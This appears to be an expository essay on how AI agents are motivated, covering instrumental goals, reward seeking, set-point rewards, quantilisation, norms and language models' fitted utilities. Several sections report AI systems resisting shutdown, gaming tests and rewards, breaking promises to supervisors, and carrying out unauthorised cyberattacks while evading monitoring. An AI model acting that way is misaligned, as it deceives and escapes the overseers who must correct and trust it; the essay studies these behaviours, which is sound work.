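The models that attacked Hugging Face wanted, or behaved as if they wanted, access to other people's computers as a means to an end. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, now called instrumental goals, and Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. An agent can usually prove more theorems or deliver more parcels if it has more money and computing power, and it can do neither after someone turns it off.

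In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this claim for Markov decision processes. In a simple case, an agent can either shut down or enter a room with three doors, each of which leads to a different permanent outcome. If we draw the rewards for the four outcomes independently from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal for three-quarters of the reward functions. With 99 doors, the share rises to 99%.

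But developers don't draw reward functions at random, and the argument needs several other conditions. The agent has to choose actions by their consequences, and its goal has to depend on what happens after it would otherwise be switched off. Extra resources or time must help it more than whatever it gives up to get them. Finally, its goal must not already give enough weight to obeying the people who want to stop it.

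The second and third conditions depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a robot makes one delivery a day, and after each day there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off for good. It could give up two deliveries to disable the switch. Over 100 days, it can expect 98 deliveries if it disables the switch and about 63 if it doesn't. Over ten days, it can expect 8 if it disables the switch and about 9.6 if it doesn't. A robot that maximises deliveries over ten days therefore has no reason to disable the switch.

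A maximiser with a modest goal can still have reason to disable its off switch. A robot that maximises its chance of fetching one cup of coffee will disable the switch if doing so raises that chance from 99% to 99.5% and has no downside. An agent that accepts any plan with a 99% chance of success has no need to disable it.

Tests of whether language models resist being switched off are hard to interpret. Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, reported in 2025 that several models sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then found that models which had resisted shutdown stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that it took priority over the problems. In those models at least, conflicting instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to keep running does.

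### Trained by reward, but not necessarily seeking it

To apply the argument about instrumental goals to a trained agent, we need to know what the agent is trying to achieve. The training reward is not enough to tell us this, because training can strengthen rewarded behaviour even in a model that has no concept of a score.

In a well-known case, researchers trained an agent on a game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end. The agent had earned the maximum reward in training without aiming for the reward, or even for the coin.

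Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, which concerns what a model does, from reward seeking, which concerns its reasons. The boat that drove in circles hacked its reward without any concept of reward. Conversely, a model might refrain from cheating on a test only because it expects the grader to notice. Such a model seeks reward but behaves as its developers intended.

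Since an honest model and a reward seeker act alike whenever the grader rewards honesty, a test has to set the two apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this in three steps:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents according to which graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.
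3. They put both copies in a situation where the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, all without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if graders reward finishing | Breaks the promise if graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
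| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed graders wanted. In coding tests, Højmark and colleagues also examined conflicts between other authorities, such as users and developers. The models' sensitivity to these authorities' preferences changed comparatively little during training, which suggests that the models had become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more responsive to documents.

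*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find this effect in a similar experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways for this result to refute the finding about o3, but it is evidence against the idea that any training with automatically checked rewards produces a reward seeker.

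Some cheating doesn't look like reward seeking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which an agent interested only in passing should ignore. They behaved more like Leibo's agents, which follow precedents. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with no submissions to copy, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

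Anthropic trained a large model on 80 environments that the company knew were hackable, to find out how far reward seeking can go. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that, in simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. The paper found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself or cared about reward beyond the current task. This short horizon makes long-term plans to avoid shutdown less likely, but the model was still unsafe, since it could do serious damage within a single task.

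### Rewards with a set point

Developers can change what the agent maximises so that more is not always better. A set-point or homeostatic reward, which works like a thermostat, pays the agent for bringing a quantity closer to a target. If h is the current level and h* the target, the agent's drive is the distance between them, and its reward is the reduction in that drive:

D(h) = |h* − h|  and  r = D(h before) − D(h after)

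Suppose a robot's battery has a target of 80%. Charging from 60% to 75% reduces the drive from 20 to 5 and gives a reward of 15. Charging from 75% to 90% increases the drive from 5 to 10 and gives a reward of −5.

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin showed in 2014 what an agent with such a reward ends up doing. If D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at successive steps, and γ is the discount factor, the rewards add up to:

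D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it gets the highest total by keeping its future drives small, with more weight on the near future. It is still maximising one number. It has no use for a battery charged above the target, but it may have reason to guard a charger against other robots, or to interfere with the sensor that measures the battery.

Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots this way in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*. The robots had one need, energy, which ran down at three different rates. In some versions they also received a reward for "pleasure" at particular charging stations. Pleasure most influenced the robots that used energy slowly, and the robots ignored it when survival was at risk. The designers did not write this priority as a rule, so it must have emerged from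 the rewards and the environment.

Language models can understand a target but fail to keep to it. In 2025 Roland Pihlakas and colleagues asked models to hold simple quantities near set levels over many steps, or to harvest a resource without exhausting it. The models often succeeded at first, but in some runs they later began to increase one quantity without limit and neglect the others, and they seldom recovered. The researchers didn't train the models on these tasks, so a reward for the task can't have caused this failure, and the cause is unclear. Today's models are much stronger and may do better.

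### Sampling from the better actions

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, keeps the score but changes the decision rule. The designer chooses a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those people take in the same situation. The agent ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

The method limits the damage from actions that score well but cause harm. Restricting the choice to a fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, therefore:

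expected cost for the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary actions

The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it. In the earlier example, 1% of answers exploit a bug and have no value.

| Rule | Chance of an exploit | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any answer | 1% | 5.0 |
| Pick from the best 50% | 2% | 7.4 |
| Pick from the best 10% | 10% | 8.6 |
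| Pick from the best 2% | 50% | 5.0 |
| Always pick the highest score | 100% | 0 |

If an exploit does €1,000 of damage, the average cost is €10 for ordinary answers and €100 for the best 10%, which is the maximum under the bound. Picking the best of ten random answers has a similar guarantee, since it makes no answer more than ten times as likely.

The bound is of little use if ordinary actions are already dangerous, or if even a small chance of the harm is unacceptable. It also weakens quickly over a series of decisions. An agent that separately picks from the best tenth of actions at each of six steps could make a harmful sequence up to a million times as likely, so the designer should apply the method to whole plans.

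Ryan Carey tested quantilisation in 2019 in three simulated tasks, including a pinball game, whose scores rewarded some unwanted behaviour. Quantilisation did better than both copying the demonstrations and maximising the score. But Carey showed that its advantage depends on decent demonstrations and a score that overestimates performance. If the score underestimates performance, either pure copying or pure maximising offers a better guarantee. Those tasks are also very different from writing software for hours, and a designer would struggle to say what counts as an ordinary plan for a model doing that work.

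### Limits and norms

Designers can also cap the harm directly by maximising the expected reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit d. A common method turns the cap into an adjustable penalty:

score = reward − λ × cost

The penalty λ rises while the cost is above d and falls while it is below. The delivery company from earlier allows one complaint a day. Its agent can deliver 14 parcels with two complaints, ten with one, or four with none. At λ = 3, these plans score 8, 7 and 4, so the agent picks the first and exceeds the limit, which raises λ. At λ = 5, they score 4, 5 and 4, so the agent picks the plan with one complaint.

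OpenAI researchers compared such methods in 2019 using simulated robots that had to reach goals without hitting obstacles. Robots trained only on reward scored higher but caused far more collisions and other unsafe events. The adjustable penalty kept these events close to the limit. But the agent breaks the limit many times during training before the penalty settles, so the method is better suited to training in simulators than on real roads.

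A designer can instead make the forbidden action impossible. Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, which cut successful cheating to almost nothing but also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks. When the models could read the tests but not change them, their performance on those tasks recovered. Like a capped cost, though, this restriction covered only what the designer had anticipated. The models could no longer edit a test, but they could still write code that recognised it and returned the expected value.

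Norm-following reinforcement learning adds rules that apply only in some situations. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes three designs. In AJAR, judging programs assess whether the agent acted ethically, and the agent's reward combines their verdict with its reward for the task. Emery Neufeld's norm-guided agents prioritise avoiding violations over the task. In Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, advisers representing different people, such as the user and the police, argue about whether a norm applies in the present situation.

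Combining everything into one reward and ranking norms first can lead to different choices. Suppose a taxi has three routes, with these invented numbers:

| Route | Expected reward | Expected violations | Reward − 5 × violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed along the main road | 10 | 0.30 | 8.5 |
| Main road at the legal speed | 8 | 0.02 | 7.9 |
| Back street | 6 | 0.01 | 5.95 |

If each violation carries a penalty of 5, the taxi speeds. If the norms have strict priority, it takes the back street to avoid one violation in a hundred trips. If the designer treats differences of up to 0.05 violations as ties, the taxi takes the main road at the legal speed.

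Neufeld and colleagues tested a supervisor of this kind in 2021 on the video game Pac-Man, where eating ghosts earns points. They added a rule against eating ghosts and had the supervisor remove forbidden moves from the trained agent's options. The agent then hardly ever ate a ghost. The game has few rules and violations are clear, so the result is little evidence of how such a supervisor would handle norms such as tact or fairness.

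An agent can also get round its norms, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance and compares to reward hacking. For example, if a delivery robot may use the fire lane only in an emergency, it might learn to set off the alarm. It breaks no rule about the lane, because its own action has made the exception apply. The ways Alcaraz proposes to prevent this require the system to consider how the exception arose as well as whether it holds.

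Norms that a model learns before reinforcement learning may not withstand it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studied versions of the language model gpt-oss-20b that had received character training, based on rules or on values, before reinforcement learning in coding environments that they could hack. The character training did not prevent them from learning to hack these environments.

### Curiosity, empowerment and active inference

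In the designs described so far, someone has to specify a task, a target or a norm. Some researchers have looked for motives that an agent could have in any environment.

A curious agent gets a reward for meeting things it can't yet predict, and the reward is typically the size of its prediction error. This leads it to explore even when the task gives no reward for a long time. But an agent can also hack this reward. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television with randomly changing pictures in a simulated maze. The agent stayed to watch, because it could never learn to predict the next picture and so kept getting the reward.

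Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, measures how much an agent can influence what it will perceive next. If the effect of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can bring about, so four situations give 2 bits and two give 1 bit. An agent that maximises empowerment avoids dead ends. It keeps its options open as an end in itself, whereas other maximisers do so only as a means to their goals.

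Active inference, a theory of the brain developed by Karl Friston, describes preferences as expectations. An animal "expects" a body temperature near 37 °C and acts to make the expectation come true. In artificial agents, each plan gets a number called its expected free energy, and the agent favours plans with a low one:

G = −(expected log-probability of the outcomes under the agent's preferences) − (expected information gain)

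The first term is an expected utility, where an outcome's utility is the logarithm of its preferred probability. The second is a form of curiosity. Such an agent therefore also compares plans by one number, although many versions choose between plans at random, with better plans more likely to be chosen. None of the three motives keeps several values separate, unlike the vector rewards that Vamplew and colleagues recommend.

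## Language models as agents and as simulated people

Unlike agents built on curiosity, empowerment or active inference, a language-model agent has no formula for what it pursues. Its developers train it on text and then usually with rewards, and its user describes a task or role in words. Researchers can still ask whether it chooses as if it had a utility function. Social scientists also want to know whether it simulates people better than an agent that does have a utility function.

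### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Their method works as follows:

1. They show the model two outcomes, ask which it would prefer, and tell it to answer only "A" or "B".
2. They repeat the question, usually ten times, and also ask it with the options in reverse order.
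3. They fit a utility to each outcome.
4. They ask about more pairs, favouring outcomes that have similar utilities and few comparisons so far, and fit the utilities again. Asking about all 124,750 pairs would cost too much.
5. They check whether the utilities predict answers that they left out of the fitting.

Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then:

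P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.6), so the model should pick x 73% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted answers left out of the fitting better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a model that answered at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

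Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones, although the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. The researchers calculated this rate by fitting a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country, then finding the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves gave equal utility. For example, if a is 0.5 for both countries, and b is 1.15 for Japan and 0 for the United States, saving one Japanese life has the same utility as saving about ten American lives.

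### Position, wording and persona

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model answers "A" to express indifference, and they show that utilities fit the model's choices better if such answers count as a tie.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) supports this reading with choices between gambles. The answer never depended on the position of the options when one gamble was plainly better, but it did in 14% of choices that traded risk against return and in 42% of choices where the two gambles had equal fitted utilities.

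But a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, would produce the same answers. Adding one dollar to the $3,000 could distinguish a gap from indifference, but raising it to $10,000 is too large a change to do so. The fitting method places every outcome on one scale, which assumes that preferences are complete, so it can't test whether they are.

Forced choices also hide how often a model would decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore adds two answer options to its questions about pairs of values, one for equal preference and one for "depends" or "cannot decide". It treats the share of these two answers as a sign of the model's uncertainty.

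Small models can fail more basic checks. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, while GPT-4o showed little or no such bias. The utilities fitted to some models' choices implied that those models liked higher prices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards. It uses a stricter standard than Mazeika and colleagues, under which a choice doesn't count as a preference if it flips when the labels change from a and b to x and y. Prompts that emphasised long-term thinking had very different effects on different families of models.

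GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, different phrasings and different labels, but giving a model a persona changes its utilities far more. Mazeika and colleagues began some prompts with a line such as "You are Joe Biden" and fitted utilities to the answers. The utilities of a simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of a simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those of a simulated Donald Trump. The utilities therefore describe a model in a particular role, as one would expect from the theory of appropriateness. A developer who has measured the default assistant can't assume that the same model will have the same utilities when a user asks it to play a ruthless negotiator.

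### A harder test of consistency

A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes may be a poor guide to preferences over new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore took 100 of Mazeika's statements and wrote six variants of each, three worse and three better, to form a seven-rung ladder from worst to best. A ladder about religious freedom might run from private prayer at home to public worship anywhere. They compared every rung with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers the fourth rung to an unrelated statement, it should also prefer the fifth rung to that statement.

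A model passed on a given ladder and statement if its rate of choosing the ladder's side never fell from one rung to the next. On average, models passed 59.5% of the time.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

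The full-sized GPT-5.4 did worse than the Mini version, which counts against the claim that consistency simply grows with size. Reasoning before answering helped all three GPT-5.4 models but made GLM-4.5 worse. When models compared two rungs directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so the failures were not due to confusion about the ladders.

The test fails a whole ladder for a single small dip, even if the model's acceptance rate otherwise rises steadily. It also passes a model that rejects all seven rungs, because that model's rate never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score but also the flattest curves, so its score may be high partly because it ignores differences between rungs.

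The rung and the statement were still enough to predict most choices. Given one case where the language model chose the ladder's side and one where it didn't, a simple statistical model could tell which was which about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when Ajayi and colleagues shuffled the rungs. The choices are therefore close to what a language model would make if it were maximising a utility function, but a developer who knows how a model ranks A and B still can't be sure how it will rank B and a slightly better A.

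### Preferences that don't motivate

A motivational model should also explain how hard an agent works for what it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven language models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. A panel of other language models compared pairs of entries without seeing the prompts.

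| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" (or translator, etc.) | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The models worked no better for outcomes they ranked high than for those they ranked low. Both outcomes were often good, such as saving lives in different countries, so a maximiser should do its best for either if effort doesn't reduce its utility. But the models had not been doing their best, because a plea improved their entries. They could still be maximisers if effort reduces their utility, but then a higher-ranked outcome should have made some difference to their work.

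Utilities inferred from a model's choices between outcomes may also predict its other choices and recommendations. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused. But a developer would need separate evidence to conclude that a model will scheme or work to bring about the outcomes it prefers.

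### Memory, reflection and planning

In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google put 25 "generative agents" in a virtual town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a paragraph about its job, habits and relationships, and a language model produces its behaviour using three additional components.

- **Memory.** The agent keeps a list of everything it observes, in plain language. To decide what to do, it retrieves the memories with the highest total score for recency, importance and relevance.
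- **Reflection.** When enough important things have happened, the agent asks itself what it can conclude from them. It stores the conclusions as new memories, which later reflections can build on.
- **Planning.** The agent outlines its day, divides the outline into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and changes the plan when something unexpected happens.

For example, an agent meets a neighbour who asked for help with a project last week. The memory of that request might score 0.4 for recency, 0.6 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, for a total of 1.9. The memory of breakfast an hour ago might score 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 1.2. The agent is therefore more likely to ask about the project than to mention breakfast. The scores determine which memories the agent recalls, but no formula scores its possible actions.

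Park's team gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agents spread the news, and five of the 12 invited agents turned up at the right time. Human judges found agents with all three components more believable than versions that lacked some of them. But believable behaviour may differ from what real people would do.

### Replicas of real people

In 2024 Park and colleagues made a more direct comparison. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans about their lives and views, for about two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a set of questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

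On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the replicas matched 69% of their originals' answers. People matched 81% of their own earlier answers, and Park and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to report a normalised accuracy of 0.85. This is reasonable because no replica can be expected to predict a person better than the person's own answers do, but it doesn't mean that 85% of the replicas' answers were right. Agents that knew only a person's demographic details reached 0.71, so two hours of conversation added 0.14.

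The replicas did less well in economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger. Their normalised correlation with people's choices was 0.66, and the interviews gave them no clear advantage over demographic details. Utility functions like Fehr and Schmidt's have been most successful in these games, but the study did not compare the replicas with utility-based agents. It shows that a language model can learn a great deal about someone's opinions from an interview, but leaves open whether the model predicts their choices about money better than a utility function with two fitted weights.

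### Right on average, too much alike

*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real people in a public goods game. Four players each have ten tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. A leader contributes two, five or eight tokens first, either by choice or because the rules require it. The researchers ran all six combinations with language-model agents and with 120 people.

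The average contributions of agents and people had a correlation of 0.915 across the six conditions. The averages rose and fell together, but not necessarily by the same amount. For example, if people gave 3, 4 and 5 tokens as the leader gave more, and agents gave 2, 5 and 8, the correlation would be perfect even though the agents reacted three times as strongly.

The leader's contribution had a larger effect on agents than on people (0.794 against 0.491, in standardised units), while whether the leader had a choice had a smaller effect on agents (0.104 against 0.251). Both groups gave more when the leader had no choice, perhaps because nobody could blame the leader for a small contribution.

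Utility-based agents would do better than the language-model agents at following a leader, but worse at responding to whether the leader had a choice. An agent that cares only about its own money gives nothing, because each token it contributes costs 1 and returns 0.4. But Fehr and Schmidt's formula for groups can explain why people follow a leader. If the other followers match the leader, a player who gives one token less gains 0.6 but moves one token ahead of everyone else, which lowers utility by β. A player with a β above 0.6 therefore matches the leader too. The formula depends only on payoffs, however, so it predicts the same response whether or not the leader had a choice. The language-model agents got at least the direction of the effect of choice right.

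The language models' responses were also far too similar to each other. Wang and colleagues report that these responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's, though they don't show how they calculated the range. They recommend using human participants in any study of differences between individuals, extreme behaviour or reactions to intentions.

A simulation whose agents are right on average can still give the wrong result if they are too alike. In an example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, 100 people in a square will each riot once a certain number of others are rioting. If these thresholds run from 0 to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and so on until everyone is rioting. If half the people have a threshold of 49 and the other half 50, the average is the same, but nobody starts.

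Giving agents different personas doesn't reliably reproduce the spread of human answers. Saxena and colleagues created 1,000 personas with the age, income, education and other details of real survey respondents, and asked how a 10% change in earnings would affect their spending. Six of the eight language models did this less well than a program that picked each of the seven possible answers equally often.

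Another of Wang's simulations, of how teachers divide their attention among 5,525 pupils, showed too little change over time. In survey data, 16.6% of pupils who got little attention at first got a lot later, compared with 1.8% in the simulation. A third simulation reproduced a classic result in which neighbours grow alike while separate local cultures persist. Wang and colleagues stress that no theory guided the agents, but the set-up made similar neighbours more likely to interact, which is the main assumption of the theory that predicts this result.

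### Markets, personalities and robustness

Some allocation systems depend on participants telling the truth. In deferred acceptance, which many cities use to assign school places, each pupil applies to their favourite school. Schools provisionally keep the applicants they rank highest and reject the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until every pupil has a place or has run out of choices. A pupil can't get a better school by lying about their preferences, but in experiments many people lie anyway.

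*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that language models reported their preferences truthfully substantially more often than people did in comparable experiments. Matching mechanisms also generally produced more stable and efficient matches than free negotiation between agents. This is good news for someone who wants an AI agent to apply on their behalf, but a city that used such agents to predict how parents would apply to schools would underestimate how many parents try to gain an advantage by misreporting their preferences.

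The models' honesty doesn't simply follow from their incentives either. Lying never helps under another mechanism, top trading cycles, but sometimes does under a modified version of deferred acceptance. A utility maximiser that understood the rules would therefore have at least as much reason to tell the truth under top trading cycles, but Hoshino and colleagues found that this mechanism did not always produce more truth-telling.

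Modellers might hope to make agents more varied by training them to have different personalities. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) trained two small models on about 582,000 forum posts and lines of dialogue labelled with Myers-Briggs personality types. The models then played pairs of characters who chose a meeting leader, organised disaster relief or argued about face masks. Three other language models tried to identify each speaker's personality type. The trained models portrayed the personalities no better than the original models did, but the judges often disagreed with each other, so the test may have missed a real difference. Many psychologists consider the Myers-Briggs test unreliable, so the labels may also have limited what the models could learn.

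*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) argues that developers mostly check whether agents stay in character and sound plausible, while a scientist needs to know whether the agents would respond correctly to a change. Results can depend on how a persona is worded, how much an agent remembers, or the order in which agents act. Many studies present a few selected conversations without reporting how much the results vary between runs.

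Modellers can address this by varying these details and comparing the effects. If a simulated campaign raises recycling from 40% to 46%, but rewording the personas can shift the starting figure to anywhere between 35% and 50%, the modeller should check that the campaign still adds about six points under every wording. Such checks are expensive with language models. Saxena and colleagues estimate that one simulation with 10,000 agents and 50 periods would take one to four days and cost $400 to $600 with the more expensive models they tested. Running it 1,000 times, as Jager and colleagues ran their much smaller Consumat model, would cost at least $400,000.

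### Motives that nobody wrote down

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, β sets how much an agent dislikes being ahead, so a modeller can change it from 0.3 to 0.7 and see what happens. With a language model, the modeller can write "you care about fairness" in the prompt, but doesn't know how much fairer this makes the agent, or whether it also makes the agent more polite, generous or trusting. Any other motives come from training, and the modeller can neither list them nor switch them off one at a time.

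Fitting utilities to the model's choices recovers part of what is lost, with the limits described above. Developers can also try to change the utilities. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to choose as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. This reduced the model's political bias, and the effect carried over to new scenarios. Such training is much less precise than changing one weight, because it adjusts the model's whole pattern of choices.

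Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, arguing that agents in many language-model simulations, including Smallville, share cooperative goals and have few objectives of their own. Competition and conflict require agents that will pursue an aim even when doing so harms others or the group. A utility function supplies such an aim directly. A language model can adopt one from a prompt, but its training to be helpful may discourage it from pursuing that aim at others' expense.

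Krabbe and Shi object that utility functions require consistent preferences, which real people often lack. Saxena and colleagues add that perfect optimisers adapt to a change of policy in ways real people don't. A language model can respond to a new policy from a description of it, without anyone first adding a term to a utility function, but it is hard to check which motive produced the response.

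### Hybrid designs

Some modellers combine written formulas with a language model. In *EconSimulacra* (Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), ordinary code calculates five stress levels for each agent: hunger, tiredness, lack of money, lack of sleep and crowding. Hunger, for instance, depends on the gap between the calories an agent has eaten and a target. The language model receives these levels along with the agent's memories and surroundings, and chooses whether the agent eats, shops, travels, sleeps or posts on social media. The code therefore determines when an agent becomes hungry, which the theory of appropriateness does not explain, and the language model weighs that hunger against the other inputs.

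Hashimoto and colleagues tested the design on 30 households, a shop and a pizza restaurant over nine simulated days. Real data suggest that attention online brings customers to a place, but less and less as crowds build up. To look for this pattern, the researchers fitted a curve:

pizza sales = a × posts² + b × posts + c

A positive *b* means that posts bring in customers, and a negative *a* means that the effect weakens. With stress levels, *a* was negative for all four language models tested, between −0.09 and −0.42. Without stress levels, *a* was between 0.00 and 0.24 and never significantly different from zero.

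The stress levels clearly changed how the agents behaved, but the comparison doesn't show that needs were the reason. Agents in the second version received raw records of their experiences instead of stress levels, so they may just have struggled with a longer and messier prompt. A version with a short summary but no stress levels would separate the two explanations. The test also covers only the shape of one curve. All five researchers are affiliated with the company behind the software.

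Code can also handle the parts of a simulation that have right answers. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which agents choose what to do, and separate programs check whether each action is possible, carry out the trades and update the accounts. If a household with €40 tries to buy €60 of groceries, the programs reject the purchase. This design fits Li and Tao's argument that a simulation should state its institutions explicitly, since markets and platforms often shape an outcome more than conversations do. Han and colleagues found few existing systems that they could describe as continuously checked against real data.

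AGIMUD, the game software described earlier, reverses these roles. A language model suggests actions and a written utility function picks one. This lets a modeller trace every choice to the function's weights and rerun the simulation with different ones, but the agent can weigh its concerns only in the ways someone programmed. If the language model makes the final choice instead, the agent can decide to put up with hunger because a friend is upset, even if nobody wrote a rule for that case. The modeller can still vary how quickly hunger grows, but no longer knows how much hunger affects the choice.
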